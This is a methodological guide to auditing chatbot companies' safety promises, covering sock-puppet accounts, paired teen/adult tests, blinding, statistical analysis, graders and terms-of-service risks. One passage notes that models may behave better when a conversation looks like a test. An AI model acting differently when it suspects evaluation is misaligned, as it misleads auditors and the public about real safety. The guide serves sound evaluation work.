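Reading code, seemingly the most direct method, suits fewer promises than one might expect. Sandvig and colleagues observe that no programmer writes a line telling the software to discriminate, and that bad behaviour may appear only when the code runs on particular data. This applies even more to a language model, because nobody can read its weights as a set of rules. Even an inspector with full access has to send a chatbot dangerous requests to learn how often it refuses them.

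Sandvig and colleagues favoured crowdsourced audits because they expected sock puppets (accounts run by software) to cause legal trouble and doubted that a few hired testers could produce enough data. The law remains unsettled in some places, but Morosini and colleagues used 1,120 accounts, so scale is no longer a reason to avoid sock puppets. Crowdsourcing is still better for some promises. If a company says that its chatbot links to official voting information throughout the United States, volunteers in every state can check this on their own phones without posing as anyone else.

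An auditor can also build a copy of a chatbot by sending a model the same standing instructions through an API. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) advises against this unless the auditor knows which model and instructions the chatbot uses, and recommends checking the copy against the original. Testing a copy can at best help an auditor prepare to test a company's promise, because the promise is about the product.

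*How to investigate algorithmic-driven risks in online platforms and search engines?* (Panigutti, Fano Yela and colleagues, 2025) sorts audits by purpose instead. Some begin when a user notices a problem, like the forum user who found no Content Credentials on images from ChatGPT. In a reverse-engineering study, researchers then vary one input at a time to learn which inputs affect the product's behavior. A risk-measuring study estimates how much the product contributes to a known problem. An audit of a commitment can follow the same order, using a small experiment to check whether age, location or device affects the result before running the main test. For promises about the interface, such as a setting that parents can easily find, the paper describes interface studies, in which experts examine the menus or watch people use them.

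They also distinguish ordinary sock puppets from "carrier puppets", accounts that post material other users may see. A tester would need a carrier puppet to check whether a social network labels an uploaded AI-made image. Because strangers may see the image, it should be harmless and the tester should delete it afterwards. Morosini and colleagues avoided this problem by having their accounts post nothing.

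Whichever design a tester chooses, it must measure what the commitment covers. The EU's Digital Services Act bans advertising to minors based on profiles of them, but it counts only content that someone pays the platform to promote as advertising. For *The DSA's Blind Spot*, Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026) ran three pairs of TikTok accounts for ten days, each pair consisting of a minor and an adult with the same interests, gender and location. They found no sign that advertisements meeting the legal definition were profiled for the minors. Promotional posts by influencers and brands, which fall outside the definition, closely matched the minors' interests. A tester who measured only the legally defined advertisements would have concluded that TikTok complied, while one who combined the two kinds would have wrongly accused it of breaking the rule. The 7,095 videos came from only three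 pairs of accounts, so the evidence is weaker than that total suggests.

### Building a sock-puppet account

The following steps use the example of a chatbot with a promised teenage version.

1. Fix the trait in the form that the product uses. Meta's auditors, according to *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), treated a user's stated age as the measure of whether Meta knew that the user was a minor. If a promise depends on stated age, the tester enters a date of birth. If it depends on the company's estimate of age, the account has to behave like a teenager's, and behaviour becomes the trait under test.

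2. Hold everything else constant. Both accounts should have the same type of device, app version, language, region, subscription and settings. They should be equally old and send the same messages in the same order at about the same time. The tester decides by lot which account gets which age.

3. Verify that the product has registered the trait. The account's settings may show the date of birth or the teenage protections. If they don't, the tester can look for a feature that the company says only adults have. This does the job of the coders in the HUD study. When a product fails to register a stated age, the tester should report that separately and keep the account in the results, because the failure may itself breach the promise.

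4. Run two identical accounts to measure noise. Repeating a question on one account shows how much the answers vary by chance, but a second account with the same traits can also reveal differences between accounts, such as a staged rollout. Suppose two identical adult accounts each ask 100 questions, and a helpline number appears in 14 answers on one and 20 on the other. A teenage account that receives it 24 times would be weak evidence of extra protection, whereas 60 times would be much stronger.

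5. Decide what history the account should have. To study single answers, the tester should start each test from the same state, with memory off and no earlier chats. A new account is the safer choice if the company does not explain what remains after a reset. To study long-term use, the tester should build up the same history on both accounts. For *Dead Men Tell No Tales* (2025), a study of what chatbots do with a dead user's data, researchers gave accounts on ChatGPT and Replika an invented name, age, country, hobbies and mock card number, then waited a day before asking their questions.

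New accounts are easier to compare, but results from them apply most directly to new users. A teenager who has talked to a chatbot for a year may get different answers, especially if the product remembers those conversations. The tester should therefore report the accounts' age and history with the failure rate. Even a carefully aged account only approximates a real teenager's. In *Making AI safety evaluations smarter*, Torney concedes that a researcher running one of the Youth AI Safety Institute's accounts by hand "still isn't a teen living their life alongside the product".

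### Before and after a new safeguard

The obvious way to test a newly announced safeguard is to ask the same questions from the same accounts before and after it takes effect. This before-and-after test removes many differences between users, but the answers may also change for reasons other than the safeguard. The company may replace the model or rewrite a filter in the same month, or a news event may change how the product handles a topic.

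The test itself can also change between studies. In HUD's 1977 rental tests, the share in which agents told only the white tester that a home was available was 19 percentage points higher than the share in which they told only the Black tester. By 2012 the gap was zero. But Oh and Yinger note that testers in 1977 asked about a type of home, while those in later studies asked about a specific one. The Black tester also always went first in the 1977 rental tests, whereas later studies randomised the order. Much of the decline is probably real, since the gap also fell between 1989 and 2000, when the methods were similar, but its exact size is uncertain.

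To separate a safeguard from other changes, the tester also follows accounts that the safeguard does not cover. If A₁ and A₂ are the failure rates of the affected accounts before and after the change, and C₁ and C₂ those of the unaffected accounts, then:

> effect of the safeguard = (A₂ − A₁) − (C₂ − C₁)

Suppose a company announces that teenagers will no longer receive advice on extreme diets. The tester asks the same questions on teenage and adult accounts and counts the answers that contain such advice. These numbers are invented:

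| Accounts | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teenage (affected) | 40% | 22% | −18 points |
| Adult (unaffected) | 45% | 35% | −10 points |
| Estimated effect of the safeguard | | | −8 points |

Answers to adults improved by 10 points without the safeguard, perhaps because of a new model. The safeguard therefore probably accounts for about 8 points of the 18-point improvement that a simple before-and-after test would show.

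This estimate assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the safeguard. The tester can't prove this, but can check whether it is plausible by running the test several times in the weeks before the launch. If the two failure rates rise and fall together, they are more likely to have kept doing so without the safeguard. If the teenage rate was already falling faster, the estimate will overstate the safeguard's effect.

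The company may also extend some of the new protection to adults, which would improve the answers they receive and make the formula underestimate the safeguard's effect. Teenage accounts in a country where the feature has not launched may make a better comparison group. In either case, the tester should test both groups on the same days and check that the safeguard has reached the affected accounts, since the company may announce it weeks before the rollout is complete.

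### Keeping the test blind

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software in diesel cars to detect official emissions tests. The software recognised a test from signals such as the position of the steering wheel, and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment.

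An AI company could detect a test more easily than a car can. Every message passes through its servers, and the company can see when someone opened an account, how they pay and whether a hundred other accounts have sent the same question. It may also unintentionally treat testers differently. For example, a system for detecting automated abuse might restrict accounts that send messages at regular intervals, so the tester would be measuring a restricted version of the product.

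Current models' written reasoning sometimes mentions that a conversation looks like a test. If a model behaves better in conversations that look like tests, the product will seem safer than it is. Testers can reduce this risk by writing as real users do, with typing errors, missing context and other questions in between, because test questions often arrive as a neat list of extreme cases. They can base their wording on how people have described similar problems in public, and ask a few people who don't know the study's purpose whether the messages seem natural.

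Varied accounts make it harder for a company to single out testers. The two accounts in a pair can match each other, to hold everything else constant, while differing from every other pair. One pair might use new phones in Ohio and another old laptops in Texas. Housing researchers also risk being noticed. Ross points out that mortgage brokers who get most of their customers through referrals would notice a sudden rise in direct inquiries. Oh and Yinger describe a design that avoids suspicious pairs by sending each agent a single email with a randomly chosen name and comparing the average responses to the two groups of names. This design needs more tests because the names are no longer compared on the same agent and the same flat.

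To find out whether a company treats the test accounts differently, a tester can ask volunteers to send some of the same questions from accounts they have used for years. If the volunteers get worse answers, the company may have recognised the testers, although the volunteers' histories could also explain the gap. Using test accounts of similar age and use would help rule out that second explanation. The tester should also finish collecting data before asking the company for comment, because contact appeared to prompt changes during the Washington Post's test of voter guides.

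Blinding also matters on the researchers' side, because, as Sandvig and colleagues warn, people who expect discrimination may subtly produce it when they test in person. Some housing studies therefore do not tell testers that they have a partner or that the subject is discrimination. The organisers of the 1989 and 2000 HUD studies did tell them, partly because testers who trained together could see the racial make-up of the group and would have guessed. Blinding is simpler with software, because a program sends the messages and the graders see each answer without knowing which account received it.

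Keeping a test secret has a drawback when people at the company respond to what users write. In a blind test of OpenAI's alerts to parents, for example, reviewers who handle real emergencies also have to review invented ones. The tester should send no more of these messages than are needed to answer the question, and should spread them over time.

A company can fix its model's responses to the published prompts without fixing the wider problem. Testers can detect this by dividing their prompts at random before the first test, then publishing one half and holding back the other. Suppose the model initially fails 40 per cent of the time on both halves. If six months later it fails 5 per cent of the time on the published prompts and 34 per cent on the unpublished ones, the company has mostly fixed just the published examples. The company also has the unpublished prompts in its logs, and may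 find them once it learns which accounts the testers used. A retest should therefore include new prompts of the same kind and difficulty.

Better still, another group can run the retest with its own accounts and question wording. The original testers can help by publishing the testable claim, the rules for writing prompts and the grading instructions. If the second group gets a different failure rate, the product may have changed or the first result may have depended on the original accounts and wording. Rerunning some of the original prompts alongside the new ones helps tell these explanations apart.

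## How many tests are needed and what the numbers show

Two groups can run the same test on an unchanged product and get different failure rates, because each tries only a small sample of what people might ask. How much a result shows depends on the sample's size and how the tester chose it.

### What a test samples

A chatbot test samples prompts, users, languages, days, and the many answers the product could give to the same prompt. A large sample of one of these doesn't make up for a small sample of another. For example, a tester who sends a thousand English prompts from one account on one day learns little about the answers Spanish speakers get or the answers the chatbot will give the following month. Users matter even when they type the same words, because chatbots personalise their answers. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) cites research showing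 this for ChatGPT and Gemini.

Prompts cause the most trouble because testers usually write them and look for wording likely to expose a failure. This is a sensible way to find faults, but it makes the failure rate depend on how hard the tester tried. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), an automated grader scored GPT-5 as 91 per cent compliant with the company's guidelines across more than 1,000 conversations about self-harm and suicide. The company had chosen conversations likely to produce bad answers, and warned that its error rates "are not representative of average production traffic", so readers can't conclude that nine in a hundred real conversations on these subjects go wrong.

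Prompts that resemble ordinary use are a better guide to how often a model will fail after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compared simulated everyday use with deliberately challenging prompts as ways to forecast how often GPT-5.4 would produce disallowed content once in use. Simulated use gave the better forecast in six of nine categories, although the challenging prompts also came from real conversations. Outsiders have no access to a company's traffic, so they can rarely estimate how often users encounter failures.

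The mix of prompts can greatly change the failure rate, as an invented example used throughout this section shows. The example again uses the promise that a chatbot will not give teenagers advice on extreme diets. A tester sends 200 requests for such advice from a teenager's account, half of them direct and half indirect. The chatbot answers 5 of the direct requests and 45 of the indirect ones, so it fails 50 times in 200, or 25 per cent. If real teenagers ask indirectly four times out of five, the failure rate for them is 0.8 × 45 + 0.2 × 5 = 37 per cent. If they ask indirectly one time in five, it is 13 per cent. A tester who doesn't know how teenagers ask should report the results for direct and indirect requests separately.

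Housing researchers had a similar problem. Ross explains that a paired test has to start with a random sample from a well-defined population, but nobody had a reliable list of all the homes for rent. For the 1989 national study, researchers therefore chose metropolitan areas, drew advertisements at random from each area's Sunday paper, and weighted the results to correct for each advertisement's chance of selection. Their findings apply to homes advertised in major newspapers, which may differ from other homes.

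A tester of AI products can also draw prompts at random from a source that others could sample again, known as a sampling frame. The frame could be every question on the help pages of the 50 state election offices, or every post about dieting on a public forum in a given month. The tester then limits the conclusion to that frame. For its January 2024 test, Proof News combined questions from official help pages and local controversies with others that its experts made up, and acknowledged that this was not a representative sample of voters' questions.

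The conclusions a test can support also depend on who wrote its prompts. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* found that Amazon's shopping chatbot Rufus was more likely to give low-quality answers to prompts in minoritised English dialects. It argues that prompts written by people can be evidence of bias against a dialect's speakers, whereas prompts altered by software are evidence only of bias against text in that dialect. By the same reasoning, prompts in which a language model imitates a teenager support a weaker claim than prompts that teenagers wrote.

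Sometimes a tester wants to know only how a product handles a fixed list of prompts. *New Report*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a test from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The wider claim is less certain, because a different set of questions would have produced a different score. If a chatbot answered 50 of 200 requests, the tester has to allow for the choice of prompts when claiming that it answers a quarter of all such requests, but not when reporting the result for those 200.

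### Comparing the teenager's account with the adult's

The tester also sends the 200 prompts to a matching adult's account, with these results:

| | Adult's account refuses | Adult's account answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Teenager's account refuses** | 120 | 30 |
| **Teenager's account answers** | 12 | 38 |

The chatbot refuses the teenager 150 times (75 per cent) and the adult 132 times (66 per cent). Let *b* be the 30 prompts that it refused only for the teenager, *c* the 12 that it refused only for the adult, and *n* the total. The measures from housing tests are then:

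> gross rate = b / n = 30 / 200 = 15%
>
> net difference = (b − c) / n = (30 − 12) / 200 = 9 percentage points

As in the housing tests, the net difference subtracts the 12 reversals to allow for chance. The choice of measure can change which group appears worse off. For availability of the advertised rental, the 1989 gross rate that Ross reports was higher for Black renters than for Hispanic renters (17.2 against 15.5 per cent), but the net difference was lower (5.5 against 8.4 points). A tester should therefore publish all four counts so that readers can calculate either measure.

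The 9-point difference also needs a margin of error. Erdoğan and Gülhan (2016), in *Alternative Confidence Interval Methods Used in the Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, give the usual formula for paired results:

> 95% interval = (b − c) / n ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

Here the formula gives 9 ± 6.2 points, or about 3 to 15. If the tester repeated the study many times, about 95 per cent of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true difference. The formula works poorly in small samples. One alternative adds 1 to *b* and to *c* and 2 to *n*, but with 200 prompts it hardly changes the result.

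McNemar's test checks whether *b* and *c* differ by more than chance would explain. It ignores the 158 prompts on which the accounts got the same treatment, because these favour neither. If age made no difference, each of the other 42 would be like a coin toss, and about 21 would fall on each side. The test statistic is:

> χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = 18² / 42 = 324 / 42 ≈ 7.7

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about 5 per cent of the time. The probability that it produces a value of 7.7 or more, called the p-value, is about 0.005. In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) compared several versions of the test in 9,595 scenarios. The traditional exact version was so strict that it often missed real differences. The paper recommends a "mid-p" version, which never exceeded the intended 5 per cent rate of false alarms. In the example, the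 mid-p version gives a p-value of 0.005 and the exact version gives 0.008.

Sending both accounts the same prompts makes the comparison more precise. If the tester had sent each account a different set of 200 prompts and found the same two refusal rates, the interval would have run from about 0 to 18 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this pairing when comparing two models, because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, and pairing removes that shared variation.

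A tester can estimate in advance how many prompts a paired test needs. Let *D* be the share of prompts on which the accounts get different treatment, and δ the smallest net difference worth finding. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the 5 per cent level:

> n ≈ 7.85 × D / δ²

When *D* is 21 per cent, detecting a difference (δ) of 9 points takes about 200 prompts, and detecting a difference half as large takes about 800. A small pilot can provide an estimate of *D*.

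### A significant difference and a broken promise

So the company appears to protect the teenager more than the adult. But it promised that teenagers would not get this advice, so even a statistically significant difference between the two accounts does not excuse giving it to the teenager. The teenager's account got the advice 38 + 12 = 50 times, or on 25 per cent of the prompts. If the prompts were a random sample from a sampling frame, the 95 per cent confidence interval for that rate would be about 20 to 31 per cent.

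A company can also keep its promise without showing any net difference. If the chatbot refused all 200 prompts on both accounts, the net difference would be zero and McNemar's test could not be applied, because it uses only the prompts on which the two accounts' results differ. Yet the company would have kept its promise in every test. The net difference is evidence about whether teenagers get extra protection, while the failure rate shows how often they receive what the company said they would not. If a company makes both claims in one announcement, the tester should report a separate verdict on each.

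### When a test finds no failures

Suppose instead that the tester sends 300 prompts and finds no failures. The true rate could still be above zero. If it is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of *n* clean results is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 per cent gives an upper bound:

> p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n

If *n* tests find no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n* at 95 per cent confidence, or about 1 per cent for 300 tests. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who reported operations without complications. The rule is accurate for more than about 30 cases. For six answers without a failure, like those Meta AI and Gemini gave to voting questions in March 2024, the full formula gives an upper bound of 39 per cent.

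Ruling out a failure rate of one in a thousand takes about 3,000 tests with no failures. Even that may not be reassuring for a popular product, because one failure per thousand requests is a thousand per million. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict failures too rare for a small test to catch. They estimated each prompt's probability of producing a bad response, then used the highest probabilities to forecast failures across up to a thousand times as many prompts. An outsider can more easily calculate a bound from the number of tests without failures, but that bound holds only for prompts like those in the test.

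### Testing a promised rate

Some claims set a minimum rate, such as detecting 95 per cent of conversations about a crisis. If a tester runs 200 tests and the safeguard works in 186, the observed rate of 93 per cent looks like a breach. The tester should first ask how often a product that works exactly 95 per cent of the time would do this badly or worse:

> P(X ≤ 186) = Σ C(200, k) × 0.95ᵏ × 0.05²⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 0 to 186 ≈ 0.13

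At 13 per cent, chance is a plausible explanation, so the result does not refute the promise. It does not confirm the promise either, because the 95 per cent confidence interval, calculated with the Wilson method, runs from about 89 to 96 per cent. *Improving interval estimation of binomial proportions* explains that intervals from the simplest method can miss the true rate too often, even in large samples, and that those from the standard exact method are too wide.

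The verdict also depends on who bears the burden of proof. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, assume that a model's failure rate is too high and certify the model only if the data refute this. That suits a regulator deciding whether a product is safe enough to release. A tester who accuses a company of breaking a commitment should instead assume that the company kept it unless the data refute that. With 200 tests and a 5 per cent risk of error, 184 successes or fewer would support the accusation, and 196 or more would support certification. Anything from 185 to 195 is inconclusive.

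Smaller breaches take more tests to detect. If the true rate is 90 per cent, 200 tests have about an 86 per cent chance of exposing the breach. If it is 93 per cent, the chance is only about one in three, and raising that chance to 80 per cent would take roughly 820 tests.

### Repeating the same prompt

These calculations assume independent tests, but repeated answers to one prompt tend to resemble each other. Suppose a tester sends 50 prompts (*n*) ten times each (*K*) and collects 500 answers. The correlation ρ measures how alike the answers to one prompt are, from 0 if they are no more alike than answers to different prompts to 1 if they always agree. With a correlation of 0.5, the number of independent tests that would be equally informative is:

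> effective tests = nK / (1 + (K − 1)ρ) = 500 / 5.5 ≈ 91

The formula follows from Miller's analysis of repeated answers. Repetition averages out the randomness in a model's answers, but not the differences between prompts. If ρ is 0.5, repeating the 50 prompts can never give the tester more than the equivalent of 100 independent tests, however many repeats there are. Sending 500 different prompts would be a much better use of 500 messages.

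Repeating a prompt helps to establish whether a model fails on it every time or only occasionally. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) collected 100 answers to each of 90 prompts from each model, and found that models with similar benchmark scores could have substantially different failure rates. Miller advises testers using an API against saving effort by turning down the setting that controls randomness, because this changes the behaviour under study.

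Translations, paraphrases and questions about the same scenario also form clusters. Miller found that the correct margin of error on a reading test with several questions about each passage was about three times the naive one. Proof News's 130 answers came from only 26 questions, some on similar subjects.

One remedy is to resample whole clusters, each made up of all the answers to one prompt, as both *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) and the software library *evalci* (2026) do. A program draws prompts at random from the tester's list, allowing repeats, and calculates the failure rate across all the answers to those prompts. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95 per cent of these rates form the confidence interval.

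### Human graders

These calculations also depend on someone correctly judging whether each answer is a failure. Proof News gave its experts written definitions, but they struggled with "biased" and spent a long time on "harmful". The organisers wanted anonymous votes, but the experts voted aloud or by a show of hands, which may have led some to follow their colleagues. It is safer to have two people grade each answer separately and a third settle disagreements.

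How testers define failure can change how products rank. In the repeated-prompt study, the model GPT-OSS produced gibberish in 6.1 per cent of its answers, while Gemma produced almost none but failed to refuse in 14.1 per cent. A garbled reply to a dangerous request is useless to the user, so a tester might reasonably count it as harmless or as a malfunction. Testers should settle this in the grading instructions before anyone sees the answers.

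Even experts disagree. The clinicians who rated ChatGPT's answers for OpenAI reached the same verdict 71 to 77 per cent of the time. Raw agreement is hard to interpret, because two graders who each fail one answer in ten at random will agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 per cent of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

> κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If these two graders agreed on 90 per cent of the answers, kappa would be only 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A low kappa may mean that the graders were careless or that the testable claim is too vague to apply.

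### Model graders

Using a language model as the grader makes thousands of answers affordable, but it adds errors that the tester has to measure. Sensitivity is the share of real failures that the grader catches, and specificity is the share of acceptable answers that it passes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a standard correction. For a grader with 90 per cent sensitivity and 95 per cent specificity that reports a 10 per cent failure rate:

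> true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = 0.05 / 0.85 ≈ 5.9%

In 1,000 answers, this means about 59 real failures, 53 of which the grader catches. It also wrongly flags 47 of the 941 acceptable answers, so nearly half of the 100 failures it reports are false alarms.

Such errors can reverse the verdict on whether a company met its promised rate. If the true failure rate were 5 per cent, this grader would mark an average of 9.25 per cent of tests as failures, so Feng and colleagues adjust the pass mark to allow for this. If the same grader had produced the 14 failures in 200 tests, the corrected failure rate would be 2.4 per cent, which is within the company's promise.

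Estimating the grader's sensitivity and specificity from human labels adds uncertainty. With 100 human-labelled failures and 100 human-labelled acceptable answers, the interval that Lee and colleagues propose runs from 0 to about 10 per cent for the 1,000 answers above. Labelling 1,000 acceptable answers instead of 100 would narrow it to about 3 to 9 per cent. When failures are rare, most of the uncertainty comes from false alarms, so extra labels on acceptable answers help more than extra labels on failures.

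Correcting the measured rate can't make up for a poor grader. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that the correction formula becomes unstable when the grader's sensitivity and specificity add up to only slightly more than 100 per cent. For example, with a sensitivity of 60 per cent and a specificity of 55 per cent, a one-point change in the measured rate moves the corrected rate by almost seven points.

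A grader that reports no failures may be missing them. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a grader for AI agents that handle transactions caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of failure. Without human labels, its report of zero failures put no limit on the true failure rate. If labels show that a grader catches one failure in five, 300 tests with no reported failures give an upper bound of about 5 per cent on the true rate, instead of 1 per cent.

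The grader's error rates must also apply to the answers under test. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar, and measured its sensitivity at 87.1 per cent and its specificity at 96.8 per cent. But the labelled set contained no pairs in which humans had written both comments, so the researchers had to assume the same error rates for those pairs. In the diet example, the chatbot may write to teenagers in a more cautious style that misleads the grader. Labelling a sample of answers from both accounts would reveal this.

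The choice of grader may matter more than the number of prompts. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three models grade 141 answers to prompts from a safety benchmark. Differences in how strict the graders were overall accounted for 44 per cent of the variance in the average score, and their disagreements over particular answers accounted for another 17 per cent. Adding prompts does not correct for a grader that is generally lenient. Using three graders and three versions of the instructions, instead of one of each, cut the standard error by 49 per cent at nine times the cost.

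Models can agree with each other and still be wrong. Torney warns that a grader may have the same blind spots as the product it judges, most likely when both come from the same company. Comparing the grader's results with human labels is still the way to check for this.

### Fixing the analysis in advance

A tester can get a dramatic result by trying combinations of prompts, graders and formulas until one produces it. Messing cites a re-evaluation which found that a malicious researcher could reverse the direction of 68 per cent of statistically significant effects by choosing the model and prompt used to label the data. An honest researcher who keeps adjusting the method can also bias the results without noticing.

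As a safeguard, testers should register their plan before the first test. The plan should state the testable claim, the sampling frame, the number of tests, the grading instructions, the main calculation and the result that would count as a breach. It should also state how to handle awkward cases, such as error messages and partial refusals. Some public registries let researchers keep a plan private until the study ends, so the company can't use it to recognise the test.

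The plan also needs a rule for when to stop testing. If a tester plans to run 200 prompts, checks the result after every 40, and stops as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05, the chance of a false alarm rises from 5 per cent to about 14 per cent. The tester can change the plan later if they explain what changed and why.

Failing to find a difference between two groups does not show that they get equal treatment, because a small test usually misses a real difference. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses equivalence bounds fixed in advance. A tester might set the bounds at 5 points either way and conclude that treatment is equal only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies inside them.

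Testing many claims also makes a false alarm more likely. If a company keeps 20 promises and a tester checks each with an independent test at the 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one false accusation is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. Holm's method reduces this risk by sorting the p-values from smallest to largest and comparing each with its own limit. With ten claims, the smallest must be at most 0.05/10, the next at most 0.05/9, and so on until one fails. The diet comparison's p-value of 0.0054 would narrowly miss the first limit of 0.005.

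The less strict Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the expected share of false findings among those reported, so it suits a broad search for problems better than a public accusation. *evalci* applies either correction to every comparison, including those the tester might prefer to leave out. A simpler solution is to name one main claim in the plan and present the others as leads for a further study.

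### When the product changes during the test

Testers cannot stop a company from updating its product partway through a test. Torney says a full assessment of a product for teenagers can take weeks, and the product may look different by the time the results appear. Suppose the teenager's account gets dieting advice on 30 of the first 100 prompts and 20 of the last 100. If an update came between the two sets, the overall failure rate of 25 per cent may not be accurate for either version. But chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in ten, so there may have been no update.

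Randomizing the order of prompts at least keeps the harder ones from all coming first. The tester can also send a small fixed set of prompts every day and record any model name the product displays. If each prompt goes to both accounts at about the same time, an update that reaches both together won't distort the net difference, but it can still change the failure rate.

If the company confirms an update during the test, the tester should split the results at that date and report a failure rate for each version. Each rate will have a wider interval because it is based on fewer prompts, so a tester who expects an update should plan for more. Finishing the test within a few days makes an update during it less likely, but the result then covers only those days.

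## Terms of service and legal exposure

To run the dieting test from the previous section, a tester would register a false age and send 200 requests for advice that some companies forbid users to seek. This would probably breach a contract but would seldom be a crime. Companies usually respond to a breach by closing the account, though a few kinds of test can lead to a lawsuit or prosecution. This section gives general information, not legal advice. Laws differ between countries, so a tester should consult a local lawyer before starting.

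### What the terms forbid

Anyone who opens an account agrees to the company's terms, which usually require honest registration. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) ask for "accurate and complete information", set a minimum age of 13, and require a parent's permission for anyone under 18. An adult who registers as a 15-year-old breaches the rule on accuracy. Google's general terms of May 2024 list creating fake accounts as a deceptive use of its services. Meta also asks for accurate personal details and bars children under 13, and generally those under 16 in the EU, according to the copy in ConductAtlas' *Meta Terms of Service*. SpaceXSI now provides Grok, the chatbot that xAI launched, and its *Terms of Service* set a minimum age of 13.

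Paired tests of Claude raise a further problem. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids creating several accounts to avoid detection, to get around guardrails, or to send "identical or similar inputs that otherwise violate" the policy. Sending the same forbidden request from two accounts comes close to what the rule describes, though using two accounts to ask where to vote is probably fine.

Rules on automation often depend on the interface. OpenAI forbids ChatGPT users to extract output automatically, and its *Europe Terms of Use* contain the same ban. Its *Business Terms*, however, allow customers to extract data as permitted through its APIs. A script that is acceptable on the API can therefore breach the terms of the consumer product, where most promises to the public apply. Google's 2024 terms prohibit automated access that ignores a site's machine-readable instructions, and Meta requires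 permission for automated data collection. Anthropic bans automated account creation and puts API keys under separate commercial terms.

Several companies also restrict attempts to test their safeguards. OpenAI has banned "unsolicited safety testing" since at least October 2025. Its current policy also bans circumventing safeguards, but a passage about training other models allows research and "model evaluation and benchmarking" within the policy's limits. OpenAI does not explain how evaluation differs from safety testing. Counting how often ChatGPT links to a voting site looks like evaluation, while sending it dangerous requests looks more like the testing that OpenAI forbids.

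Anthropic bans jailbreaking, or writing prompts to make a model ignore its restrictions, unless the company has authorised it in advance. Google's 2024 terms make an exception for its own safety and bug-testing programmes. The social network X, which offers Grok to its users, counts jailbreaking and prompt injection as misuse in its 2026 terms, according to CryptoSlate's *X claims the right to share your private AI chats with everyone*. An earlier version of xAI's *Terms of Service* for business customers went further and banned tools that "probe, scan or attempt to penetrate or benchmark" its services, so even a harmless accuracy test could have been a breach.

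A tester can break these rules with plainly worded prompts. Anthropic's policy forbids "requesting methods for restriction, purging, or compensatory exercise", so a test about dieting could breach it. Any test of refusals has this problem, because the tester has to ask for something the product should not provide. However, Anthropic says that being blocked does not by itself mean a user has violated the policy.

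#### Cruelty towards Claude

Since 12 November 2026 Anthropic has also prohibited "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced the rule in October. Goa's *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects* (2026) reports that the announcement exempts "model testing and research", ordinary frustration and dark creative themes. Anthropic wants to apply the rule only in extreme cases where a user is repeatedly cruel for no discernible purpose.

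The exemption appears in the announcement but not in the cruelty rule itself, where the only qualifier is the word "needless". A researcher who sends Claude a long series of insults, for example to test whether it keeps offering help to an angry user in crisis, should therefore record the purpose in a dated plan. The exemption applies only to this rule, so jailbreaking Claude still requires authorisation.

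#### Tools and publication

Testers who use one company's model to audit another's product are subject to both companies' terms. Anthropic prohibits using Claude to get round "the guardrails or terms of other platforms or services". A tester who has Claude write messages as a teenager and operate the account on another company's chatbot may breach both sets of terms. Using a model hosted on the tester's own computer instead of Claude avoids Anthropic's terms, although that model's licence may have its own conditions.

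Publishing a failure rate creates less legal exposure. OpenAI assigns users whatever rights it has in the output, and its consumer terms do not ban publishing unfavourable results, though they require users to follow a separate sharing and publication policy. In the United States, the Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 generally voids clauses in standard contracts that stop individuals from publishing reviews or performance assessments. It has exceptions, including for trade secrets.

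A public archive of transcripts needs more care because OpenAI forbids supplying its models' output as training material for substitute models, even if the output came from an evaluation. Testers can publish the rates they measured and a small set of examples, then share the rest with other researchers who agree not to use it for training.

### What a suspension does to a study

Anthropic's policy lets it warn users, slow or limit their access, or suspend or close their accounts. Anthropic (2026) reported banning 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025. That total does not show how many belonged to researchers. OpenAI can also suspend accounts that breach its terms, but lets users appeal.

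*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that companies have suspended good-faith researchers without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. One co-author, the film artist Reid Southen, lost access to the image generator Midjourney after using it to produce close copies of film stills. Southen and Gary Marcus published the results anyway, but losing access would make it harder to continue a study that needs repeated tests over several months.

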